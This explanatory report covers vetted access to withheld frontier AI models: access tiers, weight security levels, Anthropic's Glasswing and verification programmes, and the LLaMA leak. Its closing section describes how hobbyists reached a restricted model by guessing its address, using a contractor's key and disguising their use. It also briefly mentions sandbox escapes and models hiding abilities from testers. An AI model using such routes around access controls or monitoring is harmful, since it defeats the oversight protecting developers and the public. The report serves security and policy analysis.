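# Vetted access to withheld frontier AI models for researchers and governments

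## What a withheld model is and what access to it can mean

A withheld model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that its developer does not offer to the general public. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind normally let anyone who pays use their models. A company that withholds its strongest model can either keep it internal or give some outsiders access.

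Toby Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, written about an earlier generation of systems, describes the drawbacks of giving outsiders no access to a model. Outside researchers cannot understand the model well enough to make it safe, and its potential benefits are lost. Shevlane also doubted that any company working alone could deal with the safety problems of a very large model or persuade users to trust it. Giving some outsiders access partly addresses these problems, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse the model, copy it, or lose a password to someone who will. How much research an arrangement allows, and how much exposure to these risks it adds, both depend on which parts of the model the outsiders can reach.

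### The parts of a model

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights of the most capable models fill terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement or rules. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). These prices are out of date, but the gap between them explains why a thief would want the weights, which hold the result of all that spending.

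Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. They change from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight or input would change the output. Developers use them in training to decide which way to adjust each weight. A researcher can also use them to search systematically for an input that makes the model misbehave, which works better than guessing.

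Safeguards are measures that stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help. Some are trained into the model's weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. Others are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check for signs of misuse and block or redirect the request. A developer can switch a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for another while giving both access to a model with the same weights.

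### Why developers hold models back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected defenders of important software, in an effort called Project Glasswing, because it feared misuse. Models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so they make attacks easier and cheaper. A defender and an attacker looking for the same flaw may type the same question, and a filter that checks only the question has to block both or neither. Vetting, which means checking a person or organization before granting access, is a way to tell them apart.

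The other fear is theft, especially by a state. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it could probably stop. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can likely withstand criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at SL4 can likely withstand most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most, and RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it was "currently not possible". Its experts disagreed sharply about the highest level, though they agreed about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

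Several groups have since tried to specify what SL5 would require. The most detailed attempt is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. It is the work of a non-profit task force whose technical members include security engineers from the leading AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Its main case is a company that is close to automating AI research and whose model a rival state would badly want. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to.

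In a design for the top level of security, meant to protect against states, the company develops the model and uses it internally on a network with no connection to the outside world. "Weight enclaves" hold the machines that handle the weights directly, and a physical limit on outgoing data would keep an intruder from moving terabytes out even if every other defence had failed. Research that reads the model's internals has to run inside an enclave, on code that the company has tested and signed. This level of security makes convenient outside access very difficult. A university researcher could not log in from a campus and would have to work from a room built to the same standard, or use a copy of the model that the company runs elsewhere with weaker protection.

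RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework from model weights to know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms cannot reach Security Level 5 (SL5) without government help, because they lack counterintelligence support and gain too little to justify the expense. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that companies will probably automate AI research before reaching it. For now, any outsider who gets access to a withheld model is probably using a system that a determined state could already break into.

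### Structured access

The usual way to give people access to a model without handing over its weights is called structured access, a term from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). The developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls how users interact with it. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the model. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved users query through a web page and an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests from one program to another.

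Earlier debate was mostly about which research outputs to publish. Shevlane argued that deciding what to publish is the wrong way to control how a model is used, because a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either could not use it or found substitute code online and had full use of it. No level of disclosure would have allowed only the good uses. Letting people use a model without giving them a copy allows finer control, because the developer can monitor queries, close an account, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

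One objection to these arrangements is that they let the developer decide who may study its product. Shevlane suggested that a neutral third party or a government could decide instead.

How deep the access should go was a question for Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers to find the least access that each kind of work needs. Their scheme has four styles of access to the model itself:

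- **Sampling** is sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes with the probability that the model gave to each token.
- **Fine-tuning** is further training of the finished model, for example on the researcher's own data.
- **Inspecting** is looking at weights, activations or gradients without changing them.
- **Modifying** is changing the internals, for example altering an activation midway through a computation to see what happens to the answer.

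Access to a model can mean sampling from it, inspecting it, modifying it, or having background information about it, such as what the training data contained. In 2023, sampling was enough for many tests of what models could do. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its behaviour, often required researchers to both inspect and modify the model. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get access to a suitable model. Others had results they could not explain because they did not know how the developer had trained the model.

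Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warned against ranking these styles from shallow to deep and treating the ranking as a scale of danger. What users can do does not increase evenly from one style to the next, and one style can reveal information expected only from another. For example, token probabilities seem to be only output, but an analyst can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. They preferred to describe access by who gets it, to which part of the model, and with what permissions. In this sense, an access tier is a defined group of approved users together with what they may do.

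### Three levels

A common shorthand sorts access into three depths. Query access (black-box) covers only inputs and outputs. Partial internal access (grey-box) adds some combination of token probabilities, fine-tuning, raw reasoning text and selected activations. Full internal access (white-box) lets researchers read or change weights, activations and gradients, whether or not they can take a copy away. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned this into three Access Levels for outside evaluators. The paper aimed to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to grant "appropriate" access without spelling out what that means.

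| Level | Access to the model | Information (examples) | Working days | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning text, versions without refusal training, classifiers on or off | Instructions given to the model, dual-use topics in the training data, safeguard design | At least 20 | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, classifier responses | AL1 plus details of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 | Large jumps in ability |
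| AL3 | AL2 plus all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | AL2 plus contents of the datasets, full internal test reports | More than 20 | Step-changes, or cases where release hangs on the result |

The lowest access level, AL1, already includes safeguards-off access, which is use of the model without the filters and refusals that ordinary users meet. It also includes raw reasoning text, because Charnock and colleagues count that as output. AL1 reveals the least about a model's internals, but it can still be dangerous in the wrong hands because the safeguards are off.

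Actual access has fallen short of even this level. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 working days in the table. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted full internal access on a closed model. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach", with remaining risks that companies can handle through APIs, confidentiality agreements and the separation of duties. Those measures seem plausible for careless or dishonest evaluators. But confidentiality agreements do not stop spies, so the measures are less reassuring against a state that targets the evaluators to reach the developer.

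### Studying a model and working with it

Evaluators want access so they can learn what the model can do, whether it deceives, and how its safeguards fail. Other researchers want it as a labour-saving tool for work on something else, such as building better monitoring software or checking a proof. Evaluators may need the model's internals, or a version without safeguards, and can learn a good deal in a month. Researchers who use the model as a tool mostly need ordinary query access, but in large amounts and for as long as their project lasts, so a week of testing before release is of almost no use to them.

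The second use matters more as the models get better at research. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. If a withheld model speeds up safety research by a comparable amount, staff at the company will work much faster than people outside it. *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) calls the difference between the models available to insiders and outsiders the access gap, and a small gap access parity. An arrangement can give evaluators generous access without narrowing this gap.

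### Four kinds of exposure

Theft of the weights is the most serious loss because nobody can undo it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Remote users do not hold the weights, so each additional user adds little direct risk of theft. Deeper access adds more risk. Charnock and colleagues note that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer parts of a model, though less so when the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers.

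Someone can copy a model without a break-in through distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them to give it similar abilities. In 2024, RAND's experts mostly agreed that they did not know how feasible such attacks were. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported large-scale attempts against its Claude models. The risk grows with the number of answers a user collects, and a research group that uses a model as a tool may collect many.

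Unauthorized use covers both a stranger who logs in with a stolen password and an approved user who uses the model for a forbidden purpose. For example, an evaluator with access to a version without refusals could use it to help with a cyberattack. The weights stay where they are, and the developer can end the abuse by closing the account if it notices. RAND's security levels are of little use for assessing this risk because its report explicitly excluded the misuse of legitimate interfaces.

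Finally, the model itself may do harm during testing, for example by breaking out of a test environment or damaging a real system. This risk depends on which tools and network connections the model has during the test. Vetting the tester does little to reduce it, because the model can do harm even when the tester is honest. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, but their draft leaves specific countermeasures to later versions.

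RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has drawn up a matrix that sets types of access against risks.

### The same weights behind two names

Since mid-2026, some withheld models have been less restricted versions of models on sale. The earlier Mythos Preview had no public version. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group. Both use the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, again describes one model in two versions, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply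 for the less restricted one.

Withholding of this kind protects against misuse, but it does not reduce the number of places where the weights run, because the machines that serve Fable's customers hold the same weights as those that serve Mythos. However strictly Mythos users are vetted, a thief who took the weights from either set of machines would have the model without its classifiers.

Researchers outside the approved group are better off than they were with Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic also expects the two to be about equally well aligned, so outsiders can learn a lot about Mythos by testing Fable. But they cannot see how the model handles the requests that the classifiers divert, which are the ones that made Anthropic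 cautious. Researchers approved for Mythos can see some of those responses, but lifting a classifier does not let them inspect the model's activations.

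## Project Glasswing: Anthropic's selected users of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. In March, it had accidentally made public a draft blog post that described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its*). Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and four other security companies fell by 5% to 11% after the draft became public.

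Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners that would use the model for defence: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, which it does not name, could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code.

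Partners could query the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic expected them to search their code for flaws, test finished programs without the source code, secure individual devices, and run penetration tests, which are authorized mock attacks. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations and promised a public report within 90 days.

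The case for withholding the model rested largely on its ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. In Anthropic's test, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to exploit flaws it had found in one version of the Firefox browser and succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same test. Simon Willison, an independent developer, quoted these figures on launch day. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought the caution justified. He also checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw that let anyone crash a machine running the OpenBSD operating system, against that project's public code history, and confirmed that the code around the fix was about 27 years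 old.

### What the partners found

By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

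Anthropic did not report how many of the partners' 10,000 findings were confirmed on review, but it did for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. In that scan, Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, then examined 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were also as severe as the model had estimated. More than a third of the flaws that the model rated high or critical may therefore be false or less severe than rated, though thousands of severe flaws would still remain.

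Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the about 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. The true number was probably higher because some fixes go unannounced, and the 90-day period that Anthropic allows before publishing a flaw had only begun. Still, several maintainers said they had no spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, a tool that runs on the generally available model Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

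*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Its index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit-writing, puts the partners' version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early commentators had judged the two models equal, partly because they were looking at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

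Epoch was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending on the search also rose, partly because of Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than those tools.

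Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in this work probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves human time that the maintainers lacked. This finding also makes the decision to withhold the model look better than the headline count of flaws does. The model's clearest improvement was in producing working exploits, which attackers need but defenders can often do without when fixing a flaw. General release would therefore probably have helped attackers more than defenders, even if the partners could have found many of their 10,000 flaws with models already on sale.

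### From fifty organizations to an application form

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose them because a successful attack on any of these organizations' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

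Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and upgraded Glasswing members from the Preview to Claude Mythos 5. Axios pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. Quartz (2026) reported that bug bounty participants had spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards finding one.

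After a US government order interrupted access to both models in June, Anthropic began to offer the withheld model more indirectly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt the model directly and steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has far less room to do that. Anthropic therefore let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans the customer's own code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. It also started work with security companies that wanted to build Mythos into their own products, and created a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security.

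Direct access to Mythos widened on 6 October. Until then, Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program had given vetted security professionals looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, but no access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) added Mythos 5.1 to the programme and divided it into three access tiers. Glasswing members moved into the most permissive tier, Specialized Access.

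Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to escape from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run a model (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). If it is also less likely to escape outside controlled tests, there is less risk that it does damage while an honest customer is using it. At the end of the month, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud for US government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

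### Who may apply and what Anthropic checks

The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
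| Applicants | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Adds phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Adds single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

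An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants proof of competence. A testing firm can cite a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organization together in depth, and applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

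Anthropic can check an organization's identity and credentials against public registers, but the organization itself attests to most of the security controls. Anthropic's software enforces a few of them. On its developer console, for example, access stays off until the customer has fixed the settings for keys. A stolen key is one of the easiest ways into somebody else's account, so the current rule limits a thief's use of one to at most seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow such keys at all.

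Anthropic may reject applicants even if their identity is genuine. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, lists possible reasons: a main business outside defensive security, a legal environment in which a government could force the applicant to hand over access, and customers who are primarily military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Anthropic bans users in every tier from mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval covers work on the organization's own systems. A firm needs separate approval for each service it provides to clients using the model, and it may not yet sell a product in which customers write their own prompts.

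Approval loosens the cyber classifiers without removing them. Anthropic warns approved users that the model may still refuse some permitted work, and the safeguards against biological misuse stay fully in place. Anthropic also stores prompts and responses, runs automated checks on them, and by default has people review what the checks flag. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

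In June Anthropic made 30-day storage compulsory for all traffic on Mythos-class models, overriding some customers' earlier agreements that it would keep nothing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible customers who already have a zero-retention agreement can now keep it for that model. Anthropic plans to let others store the records on their own infrastructure, where automated monitoring would still run. These exceptions weaken the monitoring, since misuse spread across many sessions may not be visible in any single one. They also remove a store of sensitive material, such as unpatched flaws, that would attract thieves.

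Anthropic also charges less for Mythos 5.2, starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the Preview's price. Between April and October, direct access to a Mythos model expanded from about 50 hand-picked organizations to anyone on a paid plan who can pass an identity check and describe real security work. This adds many accounts that someone could steal or misuse, but the tier structure limits the damage because the accounts that are easiest to get do not unlock exploit development.

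Biologists have waited longer for access. Fable's classifiers block professional questions about biology and drug development, so Anthropic limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it worked with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) still described this Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only, but researchers can now apply. The gain over Opus may be modest for some tasks. On a 24-hour protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, run without safeguards, scored 82.6%.

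### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialized model, to verified defenders on 30 April. A TechCrunch headline noted that OpenAI had earlier criticized Anthropic for limiting Mythos. AppSec Santa also gives a recent first-hand account of Anthropic's verification, in which a block in the morning was followed by approval that afternoon. Same-day approval makes the programme far more useful to a lone researcher, but it leaves little time to vet the applicant.

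Anthropic withholds a general-purpose model with some safeguards lifted, while OpenAI restricts cyber-labeled models that are separate from its general ones. OpenAI's newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a cyber operation from start to finish. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Each company's score comes from its own set of tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to which model is stronger.

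OpenAI also runs a special access programme for life science. It assesses each applicant's biosafety measures, security controls and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but requests connected with weapons stay blocked. Applicants ask for a form through their OpenAI account representative, which suits established customers better than small laboratories.

### Who was chosen

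Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power in the security industry. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Rivals such as SentinelOne and Zscaler were not among the partners that Anthropic named. The partners' advantage may last beyond the first months, because Anthropic was already working with partners in August to build Mythos into their products, while other companies with a product in mind could only register their interest in October.

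Glasswing's first group included about 40 organizations besides the partners with a public role in the project, and one of those partners, the Linux Foundation, is a non-profit. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies", which is a fairer description of the public partners than of the whole group. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits for using the model as it gave in cash to open-source security organizations, although the shortage turned out to be of people to check and fix what the model found. Companies like Apple and Microsoft have such people and could have paid for the model. The August fund partly corrected this by directing credits to groups that patch open-source code, but volunteers still can't be paid with credits.

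There is still a good case for starting with large firms. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had a short head start and the order of their work mattered. Fixing a flaw in an operating system or browser protects everyone who uses it. A company that scans its own code also has a reason to fix the flaws it finds. A few dozen organizations with professional security teams are easier to vet and monitor than thousands of individuals, although unauthorized users still gained access to the Preview in April.

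In June, Anthropic named "safety testers" as one of the groups it would prioritize in future expansions, after more infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers. The UK AI Security Institute had already run its cyber tests on the model, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two new benchmarks from academic developers, had measured how well it wrote exploits. This research helps show how dangerous the model could be if misused, but not whether it deceives its users or whether a weaker model could reliably supervise it.

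People without access to Mythos could only read what Anthropic and its chosen testers published. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who suspected hype because outsiders could not evaluate the model, and who asked how much humans had contributed to its discoveries. Two months later, Epoch partly answered these concerns with a review that found a real jump in one skill and an uncertain jump in the other. An open evaluation would probably have shown this difference sooner.

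The gap in access between Anthropic's staff and outside alignment researchers, who study whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, was widest in the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Anthropic's staff could work with the model throughout that time. Outside groups that wanted to test new monitoring methods on it, or use it as a research assistant, could not get access unless they also defended important software. The argument from a short head start applies to these groups too, because methods for supervising a model are most useful before many companies have one like it. Giving a few of them ordinary query access, under the same security requirements, would have added little to the exposure already created by giving 50 organizations access.

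Fable has since closed most of that gap, but the verification programmes have not closed the rest. A researcher who studies malware can apply for Defense Access as an individual. But none of the three cyber tiers covers a researcher who wants to study how Mythos behaves with its safeguards off, for example whether it conceals a dangerous ability from its testers.

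## The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April 2026

A handful of hobbyists used Mythos Preview without permission while alignment researchers outside Anthropic were waiting for access. Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that the hobbyists, members of a private group on the chat service Discord, had used the model regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor or affected its core systems.

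Nearly everything publicly known about the incident comes from Bloomberg's article, which relied heavily on one anonymous source. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* pointed out that this source belonged to the group and worked for an Anthropic contractor. The source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little reason to doubt that the group had access to the model. The source's account of what the group did with it has less support, and a member of the group had an obvious reason to make its use sound harmless.

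### How the group found the model

The group looked for unreleased AI models as a hobby. Its members ran bots that searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for stray references to such models. They guessed Mythos Preview's online location using the addresses of Anthropic's earlier models and details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI and works with several leading developers.

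The address would have been useless without a login. A request to a model on a developer's servers normally includes the model's name and a key that identifies the customer. The server has to check that the key is genuine and that its holder may use that model. Here the key or login was genuine, because it belonged to the contractor's employee. Kyars (2026), in a reconstruction on a personal blog, suggests that the vendor's system then accepted the guessed address as one the employee could use. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, made a similar point in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, saying that changing a model name had reportedly been enough.

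If this is right, the system checked who the user was but did not properly check whether that user had permission to use Mythos. The only other protection was the secrecy of the address, and the group guessed the address within a day. A list of approved accounts would have stopped the request even if the address had been public.

### Whether the contractor tested Anthropic's models

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) described the employee's firm as a contractor that evaluates Anthropic models. Kyars likewise wrote that the employee had legitimate access to Anthropic's model-evaluation systems. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) instead described shared accounts and API keys at vendors with penetration-testing access.

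Anthropic's statement mentioned only a vendor. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cited unnamed sources who said the activity seemed to involve an external development platform rather than the API for paying customers. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quoted the Financial Review as saying that AI companies often use contractors to test models, but that it was unclear which vendor was involved.

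The group therefore probably got in through Anthropic's testing channel. However, "evaluates" could mean either that security specialists try to make a model misbehave or that hourly workers rate its answers. None of these reports connects the employee to an independent safety group or a government institute, or links the intrusion to any of the organizations Anthropic had selected for Glasswing. The weak point was a supplier's employee, whom Anthropic's selection of partners would not have covered.

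Anthropic later disclosed another problem with contractors in its risk report of 14 August. Over eleven months, it had run 133 million contractor exchanges with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). This was separate from the April intrusion, but it gives an idea of how much contractors use Anthropic's models. A developer that vets its partners carefully can still have many users it supervises less closely.

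### Two weeks of use

The group had access to the model for at least 14 days before the story broke. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the intrusion from journalists, although it did not say so. It also had not said when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data.

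During those two weeks the group reportedly avoided cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that members chose simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source told Bloomberg that they wanted to play with new models, not to wreak "havoc". Filters for dangerous requests would have found nothing in such traffic. A record of which account had called which model could have exposed the group on the first day, since the employee's account presumably had no legitimate reason to call Mythos. IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) recommends keeping such records.

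The group had only query access, and there is no report that anyone stole the weights. The source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord forum could get in, then China already had. The incident makes it more plausible that a state could have done the same, since a state has more money and can recruit or bribe a contractor's employee, but it is not evidence that one did. The hobbyists had a willing insider, and they were caught because that insider talked to a reporter. A spy would have kept quiet, so the lack of reports of state access is not very reassuring.

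The incident seems to have caused little harm, but that was mostly luck, because it depended on the intruders' good intentions. Glasswing's partners had only just begun to look for flaws in their own code, and a criminal group with the same two weeks of access could have used the model to attack systems before the partners repaired them.

### Meta's LLaMA leak

Meta had a worse problem in 2023, because it had given approved researchers the weights themselves. It announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February. Meta reviewed researchers' applications for access case by case, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent can also pass it on, so there is no central server to shut down.

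Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not recall those that people had already downloaded. The four models totaled roughly 220 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. By mid-March, a volunteer programmer had written software that ran the smallest of them on a laptop.

LLaMA's arrangement allowed more research than Glasswing's because its users had full access to the model's internals, while Glasswing's partners could only query Mythos. Researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA model into Alpaca, which followed instructions much better. But Meta's control of LLaMA depended on every recipient keeping the files private.

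LLaMA was also much less dangerous than Mythos. Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, so the leak mostly did a few months early what Meta was soon willing to do itself. A leak of the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would be far more serious, because anyone who had them could remove the refusals by further training.

Anthropic could end the April intrusion by cancelling a login and correcting the permissions. This would stop further use, which Meta could not do, but it would not undo what the group had already done, and the group would keep any answers it had saved.

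### How the risk grows with the number of accounts

Lindner also said the intrusion "was bound to happen". Anthropic had approved only a few dozen organizations, but thousands of people inside them probably had access.

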